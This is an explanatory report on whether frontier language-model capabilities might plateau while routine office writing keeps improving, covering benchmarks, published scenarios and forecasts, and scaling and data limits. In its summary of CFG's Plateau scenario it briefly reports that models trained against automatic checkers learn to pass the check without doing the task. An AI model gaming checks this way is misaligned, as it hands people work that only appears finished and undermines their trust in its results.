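# Plateau scenarios for language models: stalled capabilities and continuing gains in routine writing

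## What a plateau would mean, and how language models have improved so far

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large collection of writing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies build these models, and people use them to write software, answer questions, work through mathematics and produce ordinary office text. The plateau scenario is a forecast that the best models will stop getting better at reasoning, while offices use language models more and more for routine writing. Reasoning here means solving problems that take several dependent steps and that nobody can solve by recalling a known answer. Routine writing includes summaries, emails, minutes, product descriptions and other text with a settled form and purpose.

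Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. A plateau, or stall, is a period of years in which frontier models gain little new ability, regardless of changes in their price or number of users. Consolidation is the process by which abilities that models already have become cheaper, more widely used and built into other products, as when an email program adds a summarising tool. Consolidation can happen with or without a plateau.

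### Two claims in one scenario

The scenario combines two claims, that frontier models stop gaining ability and that the amount of routine writing people get done per hour keeps rising. Either can be true without the other, because the first is about the best models and the second is about how offices use the models they have.

| | B true: gains in routine writing continue | B false: gains in routine writing dry up |
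|---|---|---|
| A true: frontier models stall | Models stay about as capable as they are now, and offices still save more time on drafting and summarising each year. | Models stay about as capable as they are now, and offices have already had all the time savings they will get. |
| A false: frontier models keep improving | Models solve harder and harder problems, and office writing takes less effort each year as well. | Models solve harder and harder problems, but a routine report takes as much work as it did the year before. |

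The plateau scenario is the top left cell. It doesn't follow from the fact that offices mostly use these models for emails and summaries and keep benefiting from that use, because B is true in both cells of the left-hand column. Success in routine writing would be evidence for a stall only if it were more likely with a stall than without one, and there is no obvious reason why it should be. If anything, work at the frontier tends to make ordinary tasks cheaper too.

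The release of GPT-6.2 in November 2026 brought both new ability and consolidation, if OpenAI's own figures hold up. According to those figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the larger version, Astra, beat its predecessor by 5.2 percentage points on a test of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. The everyday version, Sol, outscored the same predecessor on a test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. An office that noticed only a drop in its drafting costs could not tell from that whether the most capable models had improved.

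Conversely, better models do not guarantee that anyone's work changes. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter essay from May 2026, discusses a record result in autonomous work that its author did not expect to persuade American companies to hand over control. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) likewise treats adoption and capability as separate trends in the background to its AI scenarios.

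### A full stop, a slowdown, or a stall in some tasks only

Claim A is ambiguous. Read strictly, it means that the models of 2029 will do about as well as those of 2026 on everything.

A slowdown is much weaker than a plateau. If frontier models had been gaining ten points a year on some scale of ability and then gained only five, they would still be twenty points better after four years, which is too large a gain to call a stall. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, forecasts that progress will return to a slower pace once one of the newer training methods takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Even so, the post treats the pace at the time as a sign that very general AI might be close. A slowdown becomes a plateau only when the yearly gains become small, and how small is a matter of judgement.

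The remaining possibility is that models stall on only some kinds of task. They might keep improving at checkable tasks, such as proofs and programs that a computer can mark right or wrong, but get stuck on judgement tasks, which only an informed person can assess. A recent update from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, points to such a gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes models as weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

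A model can be weak at a task and still be improving at it, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its coding agents (models that act through software tools) succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These figures compare types of task at one point in time, and OpenAI's agents became more successful overall during the same year. Showing that progress had stalled only on the weak tasks would require scores for those tasks that stay flat across several generations of models.

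Reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra come a little closer. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a difficulty he had thought was in the past. This is one reviewer's impression of one release, and OpenAI's chief executive has promised to work on the problem. If the pattern lasted for years, claim A would be false for mathematics and true for a good part of office work.

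### How models have improved

Developers have three main ways of getting more out of a model, and a stall looks different depending on which of them gives out.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads a very large collection of text and learns to predict the next piece of it. Suppose the collection contains the sentence "The committee approved the minutes of the previous meeting." The model gets everything up to "previous" and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "meeting" gets a slightly higher probability next time. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model has learned grammar and a great many facts. Developers improve this stage with larger models, more or better text, and more computation. They can track it through perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has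 not seen. A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave the piece that actually came next a probability of one in four, on a geometric average. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has released this measure for its own models over time and suggested it as a way to follow progress.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. For example, the model might write out a hundred attempts at solving an equation with a known solution. The developer checks each final answer, and the adjustment makes the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely. The method suits checkable tasks well because it needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, but doesn't need anyone to write out the correct working.

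Models that learn in this way to work through intermediate steps before answering are called reasoning models. They date from September 12, 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Users got only a preview version that day, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, dates o1 to December 2024, when the full version came out. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to catch its own mistakes, split a tricky step into simpler ones, and change its approach when the current one wasn't working. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, pointed out that o1 still relied on a fixed body of pretraining text. OpenAI had added reasoning that the model generated itself, for use in further training.

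The third way, inference compute, is to use more computation when the model answers, without changing the model itself. OpenAI tested the same o1 model in three ways on the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. With one attempt per question, o1 solved 11.1 of the fifteen on average. When OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, the result rose to 12.5. When it generated 1,000 attempts and had a separate scoring function choose among them, the result was 13.9. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, averaged 1.8.

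These gains cost money on every question, since a thousand attempts take roughly a thousand times the computation of one. They also depend on picking out a good attempt. OpenAI gave a version of o1 extra programming training and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 answers per problem. It scored 213 points using a strategy for choosing which answers to submit, and OpenAI calculated that choosing at random would have scored 156.

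OpenAI also noted that the limits on scaling up o1's approach differ substantially from those on pretraining. This matters for claim A because evidence that pretraining has run into difficulty, such as a shortage of new text, concerns only one source of improvement. A full stop requires all sources to yield little at the same time, including any that developers have yet to find.

It is also unclear what should count as improvement in a model. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, argues that many recent advances probably came from the harness, the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. He names code interpreters and automatic verification in particular. If he is right, a model could stall while the product built on it kept improving, and users might never notice.

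Better reasoning did not always lead to better writing, either. OpenAI had people compare anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, the first reasoning model. They preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some natural-language tasks.

The effect of a plateau also depends heavily on when it begins. If progress had stopped at GPT-4o, the world would have been left with a fluent writer that failed most questions on a high-school exam, whereas a plateau starting in December 2026 would leave it with models that already solve hard mathematics. Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender argue in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, a September 2026 essay warning readers against AI companies' hype, that the mathematical results companies publicized that summer were less novel than they looked. But a result can be hard without being very original,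 and even if progress stopped completely today, offices and laboratories would still have to adopt models that can do far more than help with email.

### What the measurements capture

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Benchmarks eventually reach what researchers call saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes one model from another. Lee's example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics on which random guessing gives 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, the best result when the test appeared in 2020, and GPT-4 later reached 86.4%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling near 93%, and since 2024 frontier models have all scored between 88% and that ceiling. Saturation looks like a plateau on a chart, but it is evidence only that the test has become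 too easy.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one attempt to get around the problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model; Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number at 41. The statistics come from educational testing, where, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying method, which places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. In simplified form:

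$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $s$ how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. On a hypothetical benchmark with $D = 150$ and $s = 0.2$, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 88%, and one at 170 scores 98%. Another ten points of capability add less than two percentage points. Each step is the same gain in capability, but the score barely changes near the top. The index can keep measuring such gains by drawing on harder tests as the old ones saturate.

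The units of the ECI are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum, so only differences between models are meaningful. A single number makes sense because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. However, the overall score could hide a stall confined to a few kinds of task.

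METR's time horizon measures task length by how long a task takes humans, not how long the model works. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

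Suppose an invented model has this curve:

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 72% |
| 2 hours | 61% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 39% |

A model's 50% horizon can be much longer than its 80% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% figure was a record at the time, but the 80% figure was about the same as for older models, so someone tracking only the 80% horizon could have concluded that progress had stalled.

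Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar, because users lack reliable systems. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short. For the plateau scenario, the choice of tasks is a more basic limit. They are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most months-long human projects require collaboration, as METR (2026) itself points out. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical scoring tilts benchmarks in general towards clear-cut work. METR's suite doesn't test the writing of emails or minutes, so a time horizon bears on claim A but provides almost no evidence about claim B.

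Time horizons saturate too, though in a different way from MMLU. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR can no longer measure the limit of its ability, and the margin of error widens sharply. Lee notes that the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices, and in May it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. From then on, a stall at any level above 16 hours would have been hard to tell from further growth on METR's chart. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are still rising fast and getting harder to measure.

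## Published plateau scenarios and the odds forecasters give them

Researchers and governments have written several descriptions of a future in which AI progress fades. An early one is *Five Worlds of AI*, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak published in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It sketches five possible futures and calls the least dramatic one AI-Fizzle. In that future, AI takes over or assists with some jobs but disappoints people, as nuclear power disappointed those who had expected almost limitless energy. Greater reliability might require so much more data and computation that people remain cheaper for most work. Politics could also be an obstacle.

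Aaronson and Barak set no date for the fizzle, but later authors dated their scenarios, so readers can compare those with what has happened since.

### When and why progress fades

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a much fuller account in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence up to October 2025 to describe four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In "Progress Stalls", frontier models stop improving soon after 2025, and the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Larger models and more training in reasoning might stop producing gains, developers might run short of data or computing power, or investors might withdraw. Public caution or government policy could also halt development. Researchers find no new idea as important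 as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in time to restart progress.

Their historical comparison is with passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag rises steeply beyond that speed. People still went on to fly far more, so the comparison fits fairly well with a future in which abilities stall but use grows.

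"Progress Slows" compares progress in language models to the discovery of antibiotics. Researchers discovered many antibiotics from the 1940s to the 1960s, then fewer once they had found the easy ones. In this scenario, models keep improving, but extra computing power improves them less than developers had hoped.

The "Plateau" scenario in CFG's *The future of AI* reads more like a story, beginning in mid-2025, when reasoning models are excellent at coding and mathematics but still get everyday physics wrong. Developers run short of good text to train on, so they rely on reinforcement learning, with an automatic checker for each kind of task, such as a script that confirms an online order went through. Models often learn to pass the check without doing the task, and what they learn in one field doesn't carry over to the next. By late 2026, progress has flattened and funding for ever larger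 training runs has run out.

In CFG's scenario, a fictional company called FrontierAI gambles early in 2027 on a training run with five times the computation of any public model. The scenario has two endings. In "A bright winter" the new model is only slightly better, so the plateau continues, AI shares crash, and by 2029 people regard AI as just another tool. In "Decentralised mayhem" the gamble succeeds and the plateau ends, and within months criminals are using models of similar ability for automated hacking.

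"Slow Burn" is one of five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British Government Office for Science published in June 2026. In this scenario, progress slows after 2028 because developers lack computing power and good data on specialised work, and because current model designs reach their limits. AI companies also lose market value in 2028, which temporarily holds back economic growth. The Office gives Slow Burn the lowest capability score on a scale of 1 to 5, but even a 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

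### What the models of 2030 can and cannot do

Hobbs and colleagues gave rough numbers for their scenarios, using the same kind of measure as METR's 50% time horizon. The table shows their figures for the best systems in mid-2030.

| Kind of task | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows |
|---|---|---|
| Answering PhD-level science questions | 1 day | More than 1 month |
| Solving challenging mathematics problems | 3 hours | 17 days |
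| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Using a computer to reach a goal | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Finding one's way around real websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour |

The stall scenario takes the task lengths that models could manage at the time of writing and doubles them once. The slowdown scenario continues past trends, but each doubling takes 30% longer than before. After less than five years, the slowed systems can handle computer tasks 60 times as long as the stalled ones can. A forecast that progress will slow by a quarter is therefore much closer to business as usual than to a plateau.

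The stalled systems have broad knowledge and can do some university-level mathematics, but they still make things up, lose track of long tasks and struggle with unfamiliar problems. People have to write detailed prompts, supply the background and check the results. The OECD also rates AI systems on nine abilities, from language to robotics, with 5 as roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on each, and in "Progress Stalls" those scores are unchanged in 2030. In "Progress Slows", language rises to 4, while social interaction, problem solving and monitoring their own reasoning rise from 2 to 3.

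A stall may affect some abilities more than others. In a variant that Hobbs and colleagues call "AI as a Narrow Tool", models keep getting better at coding and mathematics, but the gains don't spread to other work. In another, "Simple AI Agents", models stop becoming more capable in general, but developers teach them to keep track of their own progress well enough to do simple computer tasks alone. An office worker would notice this improvement, even though Hobbs and colleagues classify the scenario as a stall.

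Slow Burn's systems are much stronger. By 2030 they outperform experts in checkable fields such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and they write nearly all code. At well-defined tasks they are about as good as a competent human assistant. The Government Office for Science expects skilled people to stay ahead at strategy, negotiation, open-ended work and sensitive decisions. The systems also have trouble producing new insights and retaining skills they learn on the job.

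### What happens to office writing

These scenarios are not mainly about routine writing, such as emails and meeting minutes, but each has implications for it. In "Progress Stalls", companies keep adopting existing models and building them into other products. Word processors would then get better writing tools, but the models behind them would stay about as capable as they were in 2025.

CFG counts content creation and translation among the straightforward uses of AI. Integrating AI more deeply into a business takes years of customisation, security reviews and staff training. In CFG's scenario, the large AI companies respond to flattening progress by selling office software with AI built in. Developers also get better at distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one, so that capable models run on an ordinary phone or laptop. Drafting help becomes cheaper and easier to access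 even though the best models have hardly changed.

In Slow Burn, many office workers spend the day managing several agents that carry out routine digital tasks, checking on them occasionally. Their own work shifts towards defining problems and judging results. But the overall economic gain is minimal, because employers limit what the agents may do for reasons of law, reliability and public acceptance.

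The Office's second slow-progress scenario, "Open Frontier", gives models almost exactly the same abilities as Slow Burn does. But cheap models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best, and companies adopt AI more widely. Adoption scores about 3 out of 5 instead of 1, and the economic gain is modest instead of minimal. The Office therefore varies the benefits while holding ability nearly fixed, which separates the two claims of the plateau scenario. But the adoption score covers all uses of AI, so it can't show how much time people save on writing.

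| Scenario | Starting level | When and why progress fades | Best systems at the end | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle (Aaronson and Barak) | Models of early 2023 | No date; reliability costs too much, or politics intervenes | AI does or assists with some jobs | Some gain in productivity |
| Progress Stalls (Hobbs and colleagues) | Models of 2025 | Soon after 2025; training methods, data, computing power or investment reach a limit | Four-hour software tasks; weak on unfamiliar problems | Existing tools spread; people supply background and check results |
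| Progress Slows (Hobbs and colleagues) | Models of 2025 | After 2025; developers have used up the easy gains | Two-day software tasks; researcher-level structured reasoning | Assistants handle well-defined tasks; people review important decisions |
| Plateau (CFG) | Models of mid-2025 | By late 2026; good data and funding run short | Useful narrow tools, unless the plateau breaks | Drafting help comes built into office software and phones |
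| Slow Burn (Government Office for Science) | Models well beyond those of 2026 | After 2028; computing power, data and model designs reach limits | Better than experts at checkable tasks; competent assistants at well-defined ones | Workers supervise agents that do routine tasks |

### Which assumptions 2026 has overtaken

In the OECD's stall scenario, AI systems manage four-hour software tasks in mid-2030, a figure that was out of date almost as soon as it was published. The Government Office for Science, citing METR, puts the 50% time horizon of frontier models at 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. The Office cautions against applying that figure to ordinary jobs, but the OECD used the same kind of measure, and 12 hours is three times its stall figure. The scenario's "some university-level mathematics" also understates what the models of late 2026 can do.

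CFG's timing has also held up poorly. Its scenario has progress flattening by now, but *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only one company and could be well off, but a plateau would mean a figure near zero, and even the low end of METR's range is faster than the historical rate. In CFG's scenario, funding for large data centres also becomes harder to find by early 2026, but Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five biggest-spending American companies would invest $736 billion over 2025 and 2026.

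CFG was more accurate about programming. It expected software teams to be using coding agents routinely by mid-2026, and in June the Government Office for Science said that AI had already transformed software development.

Slow Burn is harder to fault because its slowdown doesn't begin until 2028. But some of what it projects for 2030 has already happened. The Office expects AI to speed up AI research by then without fully automating it, and METR attributes perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. On this point, Slow Burn now implies less further improvement in models over the next three years than it seemed to in June.

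None of this rules out a later stall. Hobbs and colleagues allow for rapid progress through 2027 followed by a plateau, and any of the causes they list could still take effect. But after a later stall, models would be more capable than in "Progress Stalls", so plans based on the abilities it describes would be wrong even if its central prediction came true.

### Plausible is not the same as likely

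Hobbs and colleagues call all four of their scenarios plausible but assign no probabilities to them. Plausible scenarios can differ widely in likelihood, so this does not imply a 25% chance for each. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a similarly wide range of outcomes that the evidence cannot rule out for 2030: progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically.

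Counting scenarios also can't show how likely a plateau is, because of how authors choose them. When the Government Office for Science built its original set in 2023, it started with 32 combinations of outcomes and removed those that made no sense together. Experts then voted on the remaining 13 and kept the five they found most diverse and informative. That method suits testing government policy, but a vote for the five most likely scenarios might have produced a different set. The Office used the same general method for its updated set and does not assess likelihoods. Progress slows in two of the five updated scenarios only because the Office wanted to explore two different worlds with the same models, so that share doesn't imply a 40% chance of a slowdown. CFG likewise picked its scenarios partly to provoke thought.

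Detail lowers the odds further. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, the forecaster Eli Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that working through a specific story is worthwhile even if that story is unlikely. He was talking about AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress that he co-wrote, but the same applies to slow ones. Slow Burn happens exactly as written only if progress slows after 2028, AI companies lose value in the same year and China closes in on the United States. That combination is far less likely than a slowdown of some kind.

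The OECD's interviews come closer to a forecast. Hobbs and colleagues asked nine experts, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, what they expected AI to be able to do in 2030. Their answers matched "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues" rather than a stall, though some considered a halt plausible and some considered superhuman systems plausible. The sample is small, and the paper uses information only up to October 2025.

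### Why a late date is not a forecast of a plateau

Many forecasts estimate when AI will match people at nearly all mental work, a level often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). A forecaster who gives a late date may expect slow but continuing progress rather than a plateau. Some of the OECD's experts, for example, expected fairly slow progress up to 2030 and still thought that AI would reach human level across most abilities in later decades.

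Readers can infer little from the date. Suppose, for example, that models can do 16-hour tasks at the end of 2026, and that AGI requires doing tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of human work. Task length would then have to double seven times.

| Path after 2026 | Date of AGI | Is there a plateau? |
|---|---|---|
| Task length doubles every year | End of 2033 | No |
| No gain for three years, then doubling every year | End of 2036 | Yes |
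| Task length doubles every two years | End of 2040 | No |

The path with the latest AGI date has models improving by about 41% every year, and the path with a real plateau reaches AGI four years sooner. Estimating the odds of a plateau therefore requires asking about progress over a particular period rather than about the date of AGI. That date can also move by decades depending on how demanding the definition of AGI is, even if the path stays the same.

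### What the fast forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, revises its forecasts several times a year, and in 2026 it mostly moved them earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is reached when a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become slightly shorter.

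The November revision was much larger. Lifland and colleagues now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median was around 2030.

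The main reason for the change was METR's estimate for Anthropic. The forecasters calculate that AI is making progress there 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They then extended several trends, such as the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated and the productivity gains its staff report. By most of these methods, the superhuman researcher would arrive between early 2027 and mid-2028.

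A forecast that moves this far in three months deserves some caution. Lifland and colleagues say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions, and they have not settled why their earlier model was wrong. They have also missed in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario. By July they had raised that estimate to about 75%. Progress at that pace is still fast, so the miss does not support a plateau.

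Others who follow the subject closely are less confident about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a reply to the revision, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He worries that some people treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman researcher existed by the end of 2028, unless people had acted to slow things down.

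Naam objects to the measure, arguing that at an 80% success rate, the length of real research tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would suggest. If he is right, the fast forecasts are badly wrong. But the task length still grew, so his argument supports slower progress in real work, not a stall.

These numbers allow only a loose estimate of the odds of a plateau. A 35–65% chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 implies a 35–65% chance that it can't. That second figure includes the chance of a stall, but in most of the scenarios it covers, models keep improving, only more slowly than the AI Futures Project expects.

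Deliberate restraint could also cause a plateau, so the condition attached to the November forecast matters. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody slows development on purpose, though they argue that companies and governments urgently should. If the leading companies stopped training stronger models in 2027, frontier abilities could stay flat for years without any technical limit. Hobbs and colleagues would count that as "Progress Stalls", since they list policy among the possible causes, but it would not prove the fast forecasters wrong about what the technology could have done.

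## The argument that data, computing power and money will run short

In most published stall scenarios, the cause is a shortage of training text, of chips and electricity, or of money to pay for them. The argument is that developers have improved language models largely by scaling, which means training with ever more data and computing power (compute). Each new step in ability takes several times as much of both, and these increases can't continue indefinitely because the supply is finite.

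Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which has a panel of experts assess the field every five years, endorsed part of this argument in November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the chief advances of the past five years and finds that scaling is running into data and compute constraints. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the panel considers compute for frontier models too expensive. The panel expects developers to turn to smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, so its findings are not a forecast of a plateau. Its last takeaway is that the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did, if the current pace holds.

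### Diminishing returns from pretraining

Researchers usually measure the results of pretraining by a model's loss, the natural logarithm of its perplexity, so a lower loss means better predictions. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team built to test its conclusions:

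$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model trains on. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. $A$ and $B$ set how large those two terms are, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The published values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

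Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as many tokens takes about 100 times the compute.

| | Chinchilla | 10 times the size and text | 100 times the size and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
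| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| Reducible loss (sum of the two) | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Perplexity | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.8 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.12, and the second, which costs 100 times as much, lowers it by only 0.06.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. With their corrected constants, the loss has a higher floor ($E = 1.82$) and approaches it faster ($\alpha = 0.35$, $\beta = 0.37$). The first hundredfold increase then takes the reducible loss from about 0.16 to 0.07. Returns still diminish, and somewhat less of the loss is left to remove.

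The effect of a given fall in loss on a model's abilities is much harder to predict. The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them have little to do with reasoning. Small improvements can also add up over a long problem. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem 12% of the time. Halving the error rate per step to 5% raises the success rate to 36%, and halving it again raises it to 60%. The second halving removes half as many errors per step as the first but adds about as much to the success rate. On other tasks, the loss can fall for years while the score stays at the level of guessing, and nobody can tell in advance when the score will start to rise.

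Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, looks at benchmark scores as well as loss. It found little public evidence that the scaling laws had broken down. Some journalists had reported that larger models were disappointing their developers. But GPT-4.5, one of the first models known to have used more training compute than GPT-4, scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. Scores on that test had been rising by about 14% for each tenfold increase in compute, so this result roughly matched the trend. The trend is loose, though, because training compute accounted for a little under half of the variation in GPQA scores between models.

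Diminishing returns also slow yearly progress less than a reader might infer from the table, because developers multiply compute every year. Epoch AI calculates that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At 4.5 times a year, a hundredfold increase takes about three years. As long as that rate holds, progress can stay steady despite diminishing returns, so anyone arguing for a plateau has to show that the inputs will stop multiplying.

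### The supply of human text

Text looks like the first input to run short. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which the DeepMind team found to be about the best balance for a fixed amount of compute. A training run takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so if $D = 20N$, the text it needs is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

where $C$ is the number of operations. Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs will reach $10^{29}$ operations by 2030. By this formula, one such run would need about 580 trillion tokens.

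Developers may run short of public text for training language models. In the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and repeated training on the same text. They expected developers to be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers train models on more text than the Chinchilla balance calls for. Many do this to get smaller models that are cheaper to run. Epoch AI considered it plausible that public text would run out before 2027. *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a Data Stewards essay on Stanford's yearly AI Index, warns that rapid progress may be approaching "a structural ceiling" for lack of data.

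The width of that range has little effect on when the data would run out. Training datasets have been growing 2.7 times a year, and at that rate a stock ten times as large lasts only 2.3 years longer. Epoch AI estimates that pictures, video and audio could enlarge the public stock tenfold or more. That would postpone the shortage only to around 2030, and only if training on them improves the abilities developers care about. According to the report, models still did worse on questions about images than on comparable questions about text.

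Running out of new text would not by itself stop pretraining from improving models. With the original Chinchilla constants and $D$ fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the loss from limited text is 0.036, compared with 0.163 for Chinchilla, a 2022 model. Developers could keep reducing the loss from limited model size by building larger models. But by the same calculation, even an infinitely large model would have a loss only about 0.21 lower than Chinchilla's.

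Most of the hope therefore rests on synthetic data, meaning text that models generate for training. It works best for tasks where developers can automatically check the model's attempts and discard the failures. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions, from which the model generated trillions of tokens. Volume is not much of an obstacle, since OpenAI's models were already producing around 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year.

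Quality is a more serious worry. A model can only write what it has learned to write, and that may not include some important abilities. Where no automatic check exists, developers can have another model judge the answers, but the training is only as good as the judge. Epoch AI speculates that human data on style and tone will become more valuable for this reason. A shortage of human text would then hold back writing and other judgement tasks more than mathematics or programming, which fits a stall in some tasks better than a stall in all of them.

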